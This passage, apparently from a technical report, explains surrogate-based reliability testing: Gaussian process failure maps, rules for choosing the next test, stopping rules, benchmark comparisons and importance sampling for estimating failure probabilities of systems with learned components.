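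A condition exactly on the boundary may never leave the uncertain region, because its margin is zero and κσ stays above zero. Engineers can accept a small tolerance ε in the margin. *Active learning for level set estimation under input uncertainty and its extensions* (2019) proves that every condition has a label once κσ is below ε everywhere. These labels can be wrong where the true margin is within about ε of zero. Others stop when the budget runs out. The method in *Adaptive Defective Area Identification in Material Surface* (2023), which uses the same three classes to find defective areas, stops once it has classified every candidate point or reached a maximum number of rounds.

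### When the kernel does not suit the system

All these percentages assume that the kernel describes the system. If it does not, the variance formula will not correct for the error, because it does not include the test results, y. As Betti and colleagues point out, the standard deviation for a given kernel depends only on where the tests are, not on their results. Suppose a new test at x = 1 in the worked example gives a margin of −3, more than five standard deviations below the prediction. The updated standard deviations would be the same as if the result had been 1.21.

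The tests can correct the kernel only if the engineers re-estimate it. They usually choose the values of s and ℓ that make the observed results most probable, but this method, called maximum likelihood, is unreliable with few tests. Agrell tried it on a curve that rises steeply in the middle of its range, using seven tests, six of them left of the midpoint. The method returned a length scale of 0.26, compared with the 0.1 he had chosen by hand, and he judged the resulting model very poor. If the length scale is too long, the safe region extends too far from the tests that support it.

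Engineers can check the surrogate simply by predicting each new test result before running the test. If the kernel suits the system, about one result in twenty should fall outside μ ± 1.96σ. If many more do, the stated uncertainty is too small, and the engineers should shorten the length scale, choose a rougher kernel or raise κ. The check covers only the conditions they test, so a learned component that behaves smoothly there and abruptly elsewhere would pass it.

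### The first batch of tests

A surrogate needs some test results before it can guide further testing. Moustapha and colleagues report that the first batch typically has tens of tests, and Agrell uses five or ten tests per variable in one example.

The fifteen tests in rows that gave Agrell and colleagues a smooth but wrong surface varied one factor at a time. Engineers like this arrangement because any change in the response must come from the factor that changed, and the method never shows an effect that does not exist. It can easily miss a real effect, though. If the results along a row happen to be almost the same, maximum likelihood favours a long length scale in that direction, so the prediction is wrong and the stated uncertainty is too small. Agrell and colleagues' emulator did show high uncertainty between and beyond the rows, but the results along each row did not show how the response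 behaved between the tests.

The better arrangement was a Latin hypercube. For fifteen tests, this method divides the range of each variable into fifteen intervals and uses each interval exactly once, in random combinations. Fifteen tests of speed and friction then cover fifteen different speeds and fifteen friction levels, whereas a three-by-five grid covers only three values of one variable and five of the other. The surrogate fitted to the Latin hypercube also gave a better indication of its errors, with the highest estimated uncertainty where its prediction was furthest from the true surface.

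A Latin hypercube still fixes all fifteen tests in advance, so Agrell and colleagues also tried starting with five and choosing the other ten one at a time, refitting the surrogate after each. When they always tested the condition with the highest standard deviation, the tests gathered at the edges of the space, where the surrogate has to extrapolate. Agrell and colleagues think this would most probably have exposed the A-class's weakness. When they chose each test to reduce the uncertainty across the whole space, the tests fell both in the interior and at the edges. Both rules improve the surrogate everywhere, but rules that concentrate on the failure boundary need fewer tests to produce the same map.

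### When a test gives only pass or fail

Some tests give only a pass or fail result, with no margin. For example, a vision system either detects the runway or misses it, and a simulation may record only whether two vehicles collided.

Engineers can sometimes construct a margin by scoring how well a system meets its requirements. In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, Torben expressed the required safety distance, the mission and the rules for avoiding collisions at sea as logical formulas. The formulas are used to score how well the ship met these requirements in each simulation, and a Gaussian process predicts the score for untested situations. In a case study on a small high-speed vessel, Torben found failures that would have been hard to detect with manual or brute-force testing.

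If no such score exists, engineers can model the chance of failure itself. They let a Gaussian process describe a hidden quantity z(x), which is high where failure is likely, and convert it to a probability with the logistic function:

P(failure at x) = ∫ p(z) / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) dz,

where p(z) is the predicted distribution of z at x. Because the results are now passes and failures, that distribution is no longer exactly normal, and the equations for the mean and variance do not apply directly. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the true distribution with a normal one centred on its peak.

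In one simulated scenario, an automated car approached the tail of a traffic jam in a left-hand bend. The simulations varied the car's speed from 40 to 70 km/h, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam from 5 to 20 km/h, and the opening angle of the car's radar from 10 to 25 degrees. With the car travelling at about 47 km/h and the jam moving at about 15 km/h, the car hit the vehicle ahead when the radar angle was 11.4 degrees and avoided it when the angle was 13.3 degrees. The surrogate model placed the boundary between collision and avoidance at 12.25 degrees.

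With 100 simulations each, a Latin hypercube and purely random sampling gave boundaries up to 4.5 units apart, where the units mix km/h and degrees. With 1,000 simulations each, the largest gap was 1.25 units. The Latin hypercube's 100-simulation boundary was slightly closer to its 1,000-simulation boundary than random sampling's was (3.75 against 4.75 units), but with only one run of each method, the difference could be due to chance. Each 100-simulation model was also checked on only ten simulations. The random-sampling model made no errors and the Latin hypercube model made one, but even ten correct predictions out of ten are consistent with an error rate of 26 per cent. The predictions were least certain close to the limits of the tested ranges.

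Moss and colleagues use a shortcut that keeps the ordinary Gaussian process equations. They code a failure as 1 − ε and a pass as ε, for a small number ε, and convert each code p to ln(p/(1 − p)). They then fit a Gaussian process to these values and convert its predictions back to the range from 0 to 1. They applied the method to a neural network that looks for the runway in camera images, varying the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. In 2023 they reported that the method was supplementing the evidence for US Federal Aviation Administration certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

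Engineers should be careful about reading the output of this shortcut as a failure rate, because it depends on the choice of ε. With the squared exponential kernel, the predicted chance of failure one length scale from a single passing test is 5 per cent if ε is 0.01 but 1.4 per cent if ε is 0.001. Changing ε does not move the predicted boundary, where the chance of failure is 50 per cent, because it multiplies all the converted results by the same factor.

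A surrogate fitted to pass/fail results generally needs more tests than one fitted to margins, because it treats a wide pass the same as a narrow one. It is the better choice when the margin jumps at the boundary, because a surrogate fitted to margins with a smooth kernel would blur the jump.

### Adding known physics

Engineers often know something about the shape of the response before they test. Agrell and colleagues illustrate three kinds of constraint with curves through the same three observations:

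- a bound, g(x) ≤ b, which limits the values themselves;
- monotonicity, ∂g/∂x ≥ 0 or ≤ 0, which fixes the direction of an effect;
- convexity, ∂²g/∂x² ≥ 0, which prevents the slope from decreasing.

Monotonicity can be especially useful for a failure map. If the margin can only fall as speed rises, a failure at 60 km/h means the system also fails at every higher speed.

An ordinary Gaussian process cannot enforce such rules, because a normal distribution always gives some probability to functions that break them. Agrell's method discards functions that break the rules at a chosen set of untested "virtual" points. The remaining distribution is no longer a Gaussian process, so the method estimates predictions by random sampling.

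He tried the method on predicting the pressure a corroded pipeline can withstand. The data came from a standard engineering formula with added noise instead of real burst tests. The five variables were the strength of the steel, the ratio of the pipe's diameter to its wall thickness, the wall thickness, and the depth and length of the corroded patch. Engineers know whether each variable raises or lowers the pressure the pipe can withstand. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions, and the last column shows how well the predictions match the true values, where 1 is a perfect match.

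| Tests | Constraints | Average width of 95% interval | Accuracy of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | none | 14.4 MPa | 0.81 |
| 25 | all five | 8.4 MPa | 0.82 |
| 50 | none | 11.3 MPa | 0.90 |
| 50 | all five | 6.5 MPa | 0.90 |

The constraints narrowed the intervals more than 25 extra tests did, but only the extra tests made the predictions noticeably more accurate. Narrower intervals are still useful because they shrink the uncertain region and keep engineers from designing for impossible cases, such as a pipe that gets stronger as it corrodes. In another of his examples, a robot arm with four variables and 40 tests, constraints on two variables cut the average interval width from 0.99 to 0.54 and raised the accuracy from 0.76 to 0.88.

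The constraint holds at the virtual points, but between them it holds only with some probability. Agrell added points until the probability of meeting each constraint was at least 0.7 at all 2,500 candidate locations, but a wider search with five variables still found places where the probability was between 0.61 and 0.66. *High-dimensional additive Gaussian processes under monotonicity constraints* (2022) enforces monotonicity everywhere, but assumes that the response is a sum of separate functions of the inputs. That assumption fails for the moose test, because grip affects the tipping margin only when the car is going fast enough to use it.

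A wrong constraint can do more harm than no constraint. If an engineer built in the assumption that more grip always makes a car safer, the model would rule out failure at high speed and high grip, where the tall A-class tips over. If sliding also counts as failure, the safety margin is not monotone in grip. Agrell prefers a model that breaks down when tests and constraints conflict, because the breakdown reveals an error in one of them. Revealing the error for the A-class would still have required a test in that region.

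### The cost of a Gaussian process and the alternatives

Fitting an exact Gaussian process to n tests requires factorising an n × n matrix, which takes on the order of n³ operations and n² units of memory. Ten times as many tests therefore take a thousand times as long. On a computer that performs 100 billion operations a second, 1,000 tests take about a hundredth of a second, 10,000 take ten seconds and 100,000 take almost three hours. For 100,000 tests, the matrix alone takes up 80 GB of memory. Virtual points count towards n in the same way as real tests.

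For a campaign of a few hundred computationally intensive simulations, the time needed to fit the model is negligible. Drawing the map can take longer, because computing the standard deviation at each condition takes about n² operations, where n is the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and a map of a million conditions, drawing the map takes about a thousand times as many operations as fitting the model.

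Polynomials are the oldest alternative. Engineers in structural reliability began with quadratic surfaces, which are easy to fit but can't follow a boundary with several bends. Polynomial chaos expansions are more flexible because they add up many polynomials, chosen to suit the probability distributions of the inputs. They have no built-in uncertainty estimate, so engineers refit the model to many random resamples of the tests (bootstrapping) and use the spread of the predictions as the estimate. PC-Kriging uses a polynomial chaos expansion for the overall trend and a Gaussian process for local departures from it.

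Support vector machines learn only the boundary, which they place to leave the widest possible gap between passes and failures. The tests nearest the boundary determine its position. Batsch and colleagues note that these models remain effective with many variables and few tests, but do not provide a measure of confidence. Without one, the three-way rule cannot separate a safe condition from an uncertain one.

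Neural networks can represent very complicated responses and handle far more data than an exact Gaussian process. Batsch and colleagues consider them less attractive for testing vehicles, where each result is hard to obtain and a network may overfit the few available. As with polynomial chaos, engineers can estimate uncertainty by training several networks on resampled test results and comparing their predictions. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence far from the tested conditions, where they may all make the same mistake.

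No surrogate is best for every system, and a surrogate's performance also depends on how engineers choose the next test. Moustapha and colleagues therefore compared combinations of surrogates and test-selection methods on 20 problems.

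## Choosing the next test near the failure boundary

After the first batch of tests, engineers have a surrogate model and a rough idea of where the failure boundary lies. They place each further test with a selection rule, a formula that scores untested conditions by how much a test there is likely to improve the map. Moustapha and colleagues found that most published methods follow the same loop:

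1. Fit the surrogate to all the tests run so far.
2. Estimate the failure probability from the surrogate.
3. Check the stopping rule, and stop if the estimate is good enough.
4. If not, score a large set of candidate conditions and pick the one with the best score.
5. Run the real test or the full simulation there, add the result to the data and return to step 1.

Steps 1 to 4 use only the surrogate, so engineers can afford to score 100,000 candidates to place a single test.

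One round of the loop can shrink the uncertain region considerably. With a length scale of 1 and two tests, which measured margins of 2 at x = 0 and −2 at x = 3, the Gaussian process puts the boundary at 1.5 and leaves everything from 0.78 to 2.22 uncertain. If the engineers then test x = 1.5 and measure a margin of 0.5, refitting moves the predicted boundary to 1.74 and shrinks the uncertain region to about 1.65 to 2.04, just over a quarter of its former width. They would run the next test at x = 1.74.

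Almost any sensible rule would choose these tests when there is only one variable. With more variables, the predicted boundary is a curve or a surface, and the rules prioritize different parts of it.

### Rules based on the predicted margin

The best-known rule comes from AK-MCS (active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation), a method that Echard, Gayton and Lemaire published in 2011. It scores each candidate by

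U(x) = |μ(x)| / σ(x),

the number of standard deviations between the predicted margin and zero. The chance that the predicted sign is wrong, so that the map labels a failing condition safe or a safe one failing, is Φ(−U), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Engineers test the candidate with the lowest U.

Suppose three candidates have predicted margins of 4 m, 0.3 m and 1 m, with standard deviations of 1 m, 0.2 m and 2 m. Their U values are 4, 1.5 and 0.5, so the engineers test the third. The surrogate places the second closer to the boundary, but the third could easily lie on either side because its predicted margin is much less certain.

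Three older rules weigh the same two quantities differently. The straddle rule scores a candidate by

1.96σ(x) − |μ(x)|,

which is how far its 95 per cent interval extends past zero.

Bichon and colleagues' efficient global reliability analysis (EGRA), from 2008, uses the expected feasibility function. It draws a band of width ε = 2σ(x) on each side of zero and rewards a margin for falling close to the middle of the band:

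EFF(x) = E[max(ε − |g(x)|, 0)].

The true margin g(x) is unknown, so the formula takes the average over the normal distribution that the surrogate predicts.

Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis's contour improvement, also from 2008, does the same with squares:

E[max(ε² − g(x)², 0)], with ε = ασ(x),

where the engineers choose α. Both of these rules adapt an older one for finding the maximum of an expensive function, and both have exact formulas, so computing them requires no simulation. For these three rules, the highest score wins. The table uses α = 2.

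| Predicted margin | Standard deviation | U | Chance of a wrong label | Straddle | EFF | Contour improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1 m | 4 | 0.003% | −2.04 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m | 1.5 | 7% | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1 m | 2 m | 0.5 | 31% | 2.92 | 2.27 | 11.6 |

All four rules pick the third candidate, but they would disagree if the engineers added a fourth candidate with a predicted margin of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. Its U would be 0.2, the lowest of the four, so the U rule would select it for the next test. Its EFF would be only 0.06, and the other three rules would still select the third candidate. On the predicted boundary, μ is zero, so U is zero whatever the standard deviation. U is therefore the same on well-tested and untested stretches of the boundary. EFF equals 1.22σ on the boundary, so it is highest on the stretch the engineers know least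 about.

A wrong label distorts the failure probability by the same amount whether the margin is off by 5 cm or by 5 m, which is a reason to use U. A reason to use the alternative is that a large standard deviation usually means there are no tests nearby, so a single test there could correct the labels of many neighbouring conditions.

### Where the candidates come from

In AK-MCS, engineers draw the candidates at random from the operating distribution before the loop starts. Most candidates therefore come from common conditions, which keeps the tests away from parts of the boundary that the system hardly ever reaches.

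The drawback appears when failure is very rare. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 candidates, there is a 90 per cent chance that none lies in the failure region, in which case the engineers cannot choose a test there, whichever rule they use. Moustapha and colleagues instead take the candidates from the samples used to estimate the failure probability in the previous round. Some estimation methods, such as subset simulation, are designed to produce many samples in rare, dangerous conditions.

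These samples no longer reflect how often each condition occurs. Some selection rules account for frequency by multiplying Φ(−U) by the density of the operating distribution. If the second candidate in the table were ten times as common as the third, their weighted scores would be 0.67 and 0.31, and the engineers would test the second first.

Engineers with several computers can also choose several tests per round. They group the candidates into clusters and run one test from each, because the candidates with the best scores are often close together and would give nearly the same information.

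### Rules that look one test ahead

The rules so far judge a candidate only by the prediction at that point. Agrell and Dahl (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, choose the test that should leave the least uncertainty about the failure probability once its result is in. For each candidate test, they

1. list a few results that the surrogate considers plausible,
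2. update the surrogate as if each of these had occurred,
3. calculate how much uncertainty would remain in each case, and
4. average over the results and multiply by the cost of the test.

They then run the test with the lowest score.

The remaining uncertainty can be measured in three ways. H₁ is the variance of the failure probability across all the response surfaces that the tests still allow. The other two use p(x), the predicted chance of failure at condition x:

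H₂ = E[p(X)(1 − p(X))] and H₃ = (E[√(p(X)(1 − p(X)))])²,

where the averages run over the operating distribution. The product p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when failure is as likely as not. It is 0.21 for the third candidate in the table, 0.06 for the second and 0.00003 for the first. H₁ is what engineers actually want to reduce, but H₂ and H₃ are easier to compute because they treat each condition separately. They are also safe substitutes, since H₁ ≤ H₃ ≤ H₂.

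This takes far more computing than U. For each possible response surface, estimating H₁ directly would take as many samples as plain Monte Carlo testing, and the engineers would have to repeat the estimate for every candidate test and every plausible result. Agrell and Dahl cut the work by sampling mostly near the boundary, skipping samples more than three standard deviations from it, and replacing the many possible surfaces with a few weighted ones. They also assume that if the surrogate is too optimistic at one condition, it is too optimistic at all of them, which rules out errors in different places partly cancelling. They call this assumption very crude, though it seemed sufficient in their examples.

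In a first example with one variable, the true failure probability was about 2.34 per cent. After one starting test and three chosen ones, the standard deviation of the estimated failure probability had fallen below 5 per cent of its mean, which was the stopping threshold. All three measures seemed to work equally well.

The second example shows a more useful property of the method, which is that it can test parts of a calculation separately. Engineers often calculate a margin from several parts, such as the load on a structure and its strength, and only some of the parts take a lot of effort to evaluate. This problem had seven variables, but it had only two such parts, the first depending on one variable and the second on two. Agrell and Dahl fitted a separate surrogate to each and used the rule to choose which part to test next. The method stopped after two tests of the first part and eight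 of the second. In the benchmark by Moustapha and colleagues, which includes the same problem, the methods began with 14 tests of the complete seven-variable function before choosing any further tests. The counts are not directly comparable, because one set is for parts and the other for the whole function, but it is plausible that testing the parts separately means needing fewer tests. The engineers of a ship with a learned obstacle detector could similarly test the detector's range in different weather separately from the ship's stopping distance at different speeds.

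Looking only one test ahead is not optimal, because sometimes two tests are informative together although neither is informative alone. But planning the whole campaign in advance quickly becomes impossible. With ten candidate tests and three plausible results for each, looking one test ahead means considering 30 cases, and looking five tests ahead means considering about 24 million.

Multiplying the expected remaining uncertainty by the cost can also favor a useless test. Suppose the remaining uncertainty is 1. A test that costs 1 and should halve the uncertainty scores 0.5, while a test that costs 0.1 and would not reduce it scores 0.1. The rule picks the lowest score, so it would choose the second test. Agrell and Dahl say they had no particular reason for using a product and that other combinations are possible. Dividing the expected reduction in uncertainty by the cost would avoid this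 problem.

They also recommend a pessimistic prior mean, so that the surrogate predicts failure wherever there is no evidence. In their one-variable example, the surrogate gives a condition far from every test a 94 per cent chance of failure. Gaps in the testing therefore raise the estimated failure probability.

### Aiming for a 1 per cent chance of failure

About half of the tests run on the predicted boundary fail. These failures are harmless in a simulation but can be expensive or dangerous with real equipment. Operators also usually want to know how far they can push the system while the risk remains acceptable, rather than where it fails half the time.

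Agrell and colleagues therefore modified the contour improvement rule to look for conditions where the chance of failure is 1 per cent. Their example has two variables and a response that becomes more dangerous as it rises. They compare the predicted response with the system's capacity, which is the level it can withstand. The capacity is also uncertain, so it has a probability distribution. A condition's chance of failure is the chance that the response exceeds the capacity. The map shows conditions with a chance of failure below 0.1 per cent in blue, around 1 per cent in orange and above 10 per cent in red.

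Suppose the capacity is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. If the engineers know the response exactly, the chance of failure reaches 1 per cent at a response of 7.7. If the surrogate predicts the response with a standard deviation of 1, the combined standard deviation is √2, and the chance of failure reaches 1 per cent at a predicted response of 6.7. The contour therefore lies further from failure where the engineers know less about the response. Testing there reduces that uncertainty, which moves the contour outwards and gives the operators more room, until only the uncertainty about the capacity is left.

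If the surrogate's predictions are accurate, only about one test in a hundred on this contour will fail, but these tests provide less information about where the system actually breaks. The contour also depends on the tail of the predicted distribution, which is more sensitive to a badly chosen kernel than the point where failure is 50% likely.

### Following a pass/fail boundary without a surrogate

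When there are only two variables and each test gives a pass or a fail, engineers can trace the boundary directly. Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D black box Classifier Functions*, describe how:

1. Find one condition that passes and one that fails.
2. Test the point halfway between them and keep halving the gap until a pass and a fail lie less than a chosen distance ε apart. The boundary must cross the line between them.
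3. Test the point ahead that lies at distance ε from both. If it passes, it replaces the previous pass, and if it fails, it replaces the previous fail. The new pair again has the boundary between it.
4. Repeat step 3 until the path returns to its starting point. If the path reaches the edge of the operational space, follow the edge until the boundary reappears.

Every test after step 2 lies within ε of the boundary. The method assumes that the same condition always gives the same result. Unlike a Gaussian process, it makes no assumption about how smoothly the margin varies, so it works equally well when the margin jumps.

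Goutham and colleagues tried it on a standard model of a small power grid with two renewable generators, one supplying up to 10 MW and the other up to 7 MW. A condition failed if the grid could not meet demand within its technical limits. Tracing the boundary to within 0.1 MW took 282 tests, and tracing it to within 0.01 MW took 2,866. Step 2 used only seven tests in the first case and ten in the second. The rest were spent following the boundary, so ten times the precision requires about ten times as many tests.

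They also compared EDGE with an evenly spaced grid and with a support vector machine that repeatedly chose new tests on its own predicted boundary. The table shows the results for three mathematical test functions with ε = 0.1, where the support vector machine had the same number of tests as EDGE. The error measures the average distance between the estimated and true boundaries.

| Test function | Tests, EDGE | Tests, grid | Error, EDGE | Error, grid | Error, support vector machine |
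|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 973 | 14,641 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Goldstein–Price | 1,101 | 23,711 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Beale | 909 | 17,061 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.52 |

EDGE was as accurate as the grid with about a twentieth of the tests. Its lead over the support vector machine is harder to interpret, because the support vector machine used default kernel settings and better ones might have reduced its errors. The comparison did not include a Gaussian process with U or any of the other rules above. About a thousand tests for two variables is a large budget for structural reliability, where methods often stop after a few dozen.

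EDGE also traces only one closed boundary, since its path ends where it began, so it would miss a second failure region elsewhere. It tests stretches of the boundary that the system will never reach as densely as those it reaches daily. And it works only in two dimensions, because the boundary in three is a surface, which no single path can cover. Goutham and colleagues plan to extend it to more dimensions, but the number of tests needed to cover a surface at spacing ε grows as 1/ε², so the extension would need many more tests.

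### When to stop

Engineers get a wrong map if they stop testing too early and waste tests if they stop too late. Moustapha and colleagues describe three kinds of stopping rule.

The first kind of stopping rule uses the selection score. AK-MCS stops when U exceeds 2 for every candidate, so each label has at most a 2.3 per cent chance of being wrong. EGRA stops when EFF is below 0.001 everywhere. Both rules tend to cause many unnecessary tests, because a few doubtful candidates can keep the loop running. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates fail and five others are still in doubt, those five can change the estimated failure probability by at most 0.5 per cent of its value. Some engineers therefore stop when only a small share of the candidates remains in doubt.

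The second kind of stopping rule puts bounds on the failure probability. Engineers calculate it once with the pessimistic margin μ − 2σ and once with the optimistic margin μ + 2σ, and stop when the two results are close enough. The benchmark compares the two results on the scale of the reliability index, β = −Φ⁻¹(P), where P is the failure probability. The two values of β must differ by no more than 1 per cent, three rounds in a row. At β = 3.72, which corresponds to a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, this allows a gap of about 15 per cent between the two failure probabilities.

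The third kind checks whether the estimate has settled. In the benchmark, the loop stops once β has changed by no more than 0.5 per cent in each of three consecutive rounds. This rule needs no uncertainty estimate, so it works with any surrogate. However, the estimate can also stay the same because the last few tests added no new information. If the engineers have found only one of two failure regions, further tests along its boundary will soon stop changing the estimate, and the loop will end before they find the second.

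The first two kinds are also vulnerable to this, because they rely on the surrogate's standard deviation. In the benchmark, the Gaussian process returns to an average fitted to the tests when it is far from all of them. If almost all of the first batch are passes by a wide margin, this average might be 3, with a standard deviation of 1. Every unexplored condition then has a U of about 3 and counts as safe, although nobody has tested anything near it. A pessimistic prior mean guards against this error. A prior mean of zero also helps, because it gives unexplored conditions a U close to 0, so the method tends to test them.

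Requiring a stopping rule to hold for several rounds reduces the risk of stopping too early. Two or three rounds are usual, though some methods require ten. Engineers can also combine the second and third kinds of rule, but this did not noticeably improve results overall in the benchmark. With many variables, the standard deviation of a Gaussian process hardly shrinks as tests accumulate, so the bounds may never come close enough together, and engineers then have to rely on stability or their budget. Whichever stopping rule they use, they still need exploratory tests drawn from the operating distribution.

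### How the combinations compare

Moustapha and colleagues treated the surrogate, the selection rule, the stopping rule and the method of estimating the failure probability as interchangeable parts. They combined these into 39 strategies and applied each to 20 problems, usually 15 times with different starting tests. Including two methods that use no surrogate, they ran 12,300 analyses. The problems had between 2 and 100 variables and failure probabilities from 3 per cent to about 1 in 8 million. Each strategy began with two tests per variable, with a minimum of ten, and could then add up to 100 tests plus ten per variable.

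No strategy was best on every problem. The best overall combined PC-Kriging, subset simulation, the U selection rule and either the bounds or the combined stopping rule. About half of the top results used PC-Kriging. U did better than EFF, whose performance dropped considerably as the number of variables grew. The authors point out that the selection rules they tested were all very similar, so the results give little evidence about rules that look ahead or take the operating distribution into account.

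If the number of tests matters most, the ranking changes, and PC-Kriging with subset simulation, EFF and the stability rule comes first. In 69 per cent of its runs, it needed less than twice as many tests as the sufficiently accurate strategy that used the fewest, and in 88 per cent less than five times as many. A strategy counted as sufficiently accurate if its error in β was at most 5 per cent. For a true failure probability of 10⁻⁴, any estimate from about 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ meets this limit, which may be too generous for a safety case.

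With 20 or more variables, the recommendations are different:

| | Fewer than 20 variables | 20 to 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | PC-Kriging | Polynomial chaos |
| Selection rule | U | Disagreement among resampled models |
| Stopping rule | Bounds or combined | Bounds or combined for accuracy, stability to save tests |

The selection rule in the right-hand column uses the resampled models from which the uncertainty of polynomial chaos is estimated. Engineers choose the candidate on which these models are most evenly split between pass and failure. If 55 of 100 models predict a pass and 45 a failure, the candidate's score is (55 − 45)/100 = 0.1, and engineers test the candidate with the lowest score.

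One of the hardest problems had 100 variables. Another had only two, but it had four separate failure regions with a combined probability of less than one in a million. Plain Monte Carlo simulation and importance sampling still failed on the four-region problem when Moustapha and colleagues estimated the failure probabilities from the true functions instead of surrogates, so inaccurate surrogates were not the main reason for the difficulty. Ten million random samples would contain only about eight failures, and the importance sampling concentrated on a single failure point, which cannot represent four regions. Engineers who choose their tests well can therefore still get the wrong failure probability if they use an unsuitable method to calculate it.

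The same researchers also entered their preferred combination in a blind challenge run by the Dutch research organisation TNO. Competitors could submit conditions and receive results but never saw the functions. They report that their entry was the most accurate and efficient on 24 of 27 problems, against eight other research groups. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark, because they could not adapt their method to the functions.

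Neither result shows which strategy suits an AI-influenced system. Eighteen of the 20 benchmark problems are mathematical formulas and two are models of a transmission tower, so none contains a learned component whose margin might change abruptly. The benchmark also leaves out problems that change over time, problems with hundreds of variables and systems with several separate failure criteria. An autonomous ship in traffic has all three features. Its situation changes from second to second, its cameras supply far more than a hundred inputs, and it can fail by colliding, running aground or losing power. Its engineers would do better to try two or three strategies on a simplified simulation of their own ship, where they can run enough random tests to know the right answer.

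## Estimating the probability of failure

Engineers who concentrate their tests near the failure boundary cannot use the fraction of tests that fail as an estimate of the failure probability. When Moss and colleagues tested their neural runway detector in simulation, 571 of the 999 tests failed (57 per cent), but they estimated the failure probability at 0.58 per cent, about a hundred times lower. The figures differ because the selection rules mostly chose conditions in which failure was likely, and the failure probability depends on how often an aircraft meets those conditions.

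The taller car from the moose test shows the same effect. On the dry bend it tips at about 51.5 km/h. Drivers' speeds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 km/h and a standard deviation of 5 km/h. If engineers spread their tests evenly from 46.5 to 56.5 km/h, half of them fail. If they spread the tests evenly from 50.5 to 60.5 km/h, 90 per cent fail. At drivers' speeds, the failure probability is 1.1 per cent in both cases.

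### Replacing the boundary with a plane

The first-order reliability method needs very few tests, because it replaces the whole boundary with a flat surface:

1. Rescale the variables so that they are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The most common condition is then at the origin, and conditions become rarer at the same rate in every direction.
2. Find the point on the failure boundary that is closest to the origin. This is the most probable failure point, and its distance from the origin is β.
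3. Replace the boundary with the plane that touches it at this point. The probability of lying beyond the plane is Φ(−β).

For the car, 51.5 km/h is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the failure probability is Φ(−2.3), or 1.1 per cent. This is exact because the boundary is a single point with only one variable.

With more variables, the boundary can curve. Suppose a system with two variables fails everywhere outside a circle of radius 3. The method picks one point on the circle and returns Φ(−3), or 0.13 per cent. The true failure probability is e⁻⁴·⁵, or 1.1 per cent, eight times as high. A second-order version of the method fits a curved surface instead of a plane, but still only around one point.

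A similar error occurs when a system has several failure regions. For example, a system that fails whenever either of two variables is more than 3 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, has four failure regions with a combined probability of 0.54 per cent. The first-order method finds one of them and again returns 0.13 per cent. The error is larger if the search finds a region 4 standard deviations away and misses one at 3. The estimate is then more than 40 times too low, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

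Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, add that these methods often need the slopes of the margin, which can take too much computation to find. A test that gives only a pass or a fail has no slope. The most probable failure point is still a useful starting point for other methods.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers test risky conditions more often than they occur and correct each result with a weight. Let p(x) be the density of the operating distribution and q(x) the density from which the engineers actually draw their tests, called the proposal. Each test gets the weight

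w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

and the estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of all tests, N. A test at a condition that the engineers chose 18 times as often as it occurs therefore counts for one eighteenth.

For the car, the engineers could draw speeds from a normal distribution with its mean at the boundary, 51.5 km/h, and the same standard deviation of 5 km/h.

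| Speed | Result | Weight | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 km/h | stays upright | 0.89 | 0 |
| 50 km/h | stays upright | 0.14 | 0 |
| 52 km/h | tips | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 55 km/h | tips | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 60 km/h | tips | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

About half of these tests fail, but the failures have such small weights that the estimate averages 1.1 per cent. Reaching a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 260 tests, compared with about 9,200 for plain Monte Carlo testing. The reduction in tests is greater when failures are rarer. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and a flat boundary in a known position, 540 tests are enough, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo.

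The variance of the estimate is

(1/N) (∫ p(x)²/q(x) dx − P²),

where the integral runs over the failure region and P is the failure probability. It drops to zero if q(x) equals p(x)/P inside the failure region and zero outside it. With this ideal proposal, every test fails and has a weight of exactly P, so a single test gives the right answer. Engineers can't use it directly, because they would need to know P and the whole failure region beforehand. They can approximate it, though, and a surrogate model is a natural way to do so.

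### The danger of large weights

Importance sampling can be less accurate than plain Monte Carlo testing if q(x) is tiny somewhere in the failure region where p(x) is not, because the p²/q term in the variance formula becomes very large there.

Suppose the car also has a learned steering assistant that fails on this bend below 28.5 km/h. Such low speeds are as rare as speeds above 51.5 km/h, so the true failure probability is now 2.1 per cent. The proposal centred on 51.5 km/h produces a speed below 28.5 km/h only about once in 470,000 tests. With 1,000 tests, the engineers will almost certainly see none of these low-speed failures and report 1.1 per cent, with an apparent relative error of only 5 per cent. If one test does fall just below 28.5 km/h, its weight of about 2,800 would raise the estimated failure probability to about 280 per cent.

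A defensive mixture prevents such weights. The engineers draw a share α of their tests from a proposal s(x) aimed at the failure region and the rest from the operating distribution:

q(x) = αs(x) + (1−α)p(x).

Since q(x) is never less than (1−α)p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1−α), which is 10 when α = 0.9. If the car had only its original failure region, a 10 per cent error would require at most about 305 tests with the mixture, a small increase from the 260 needed without it.

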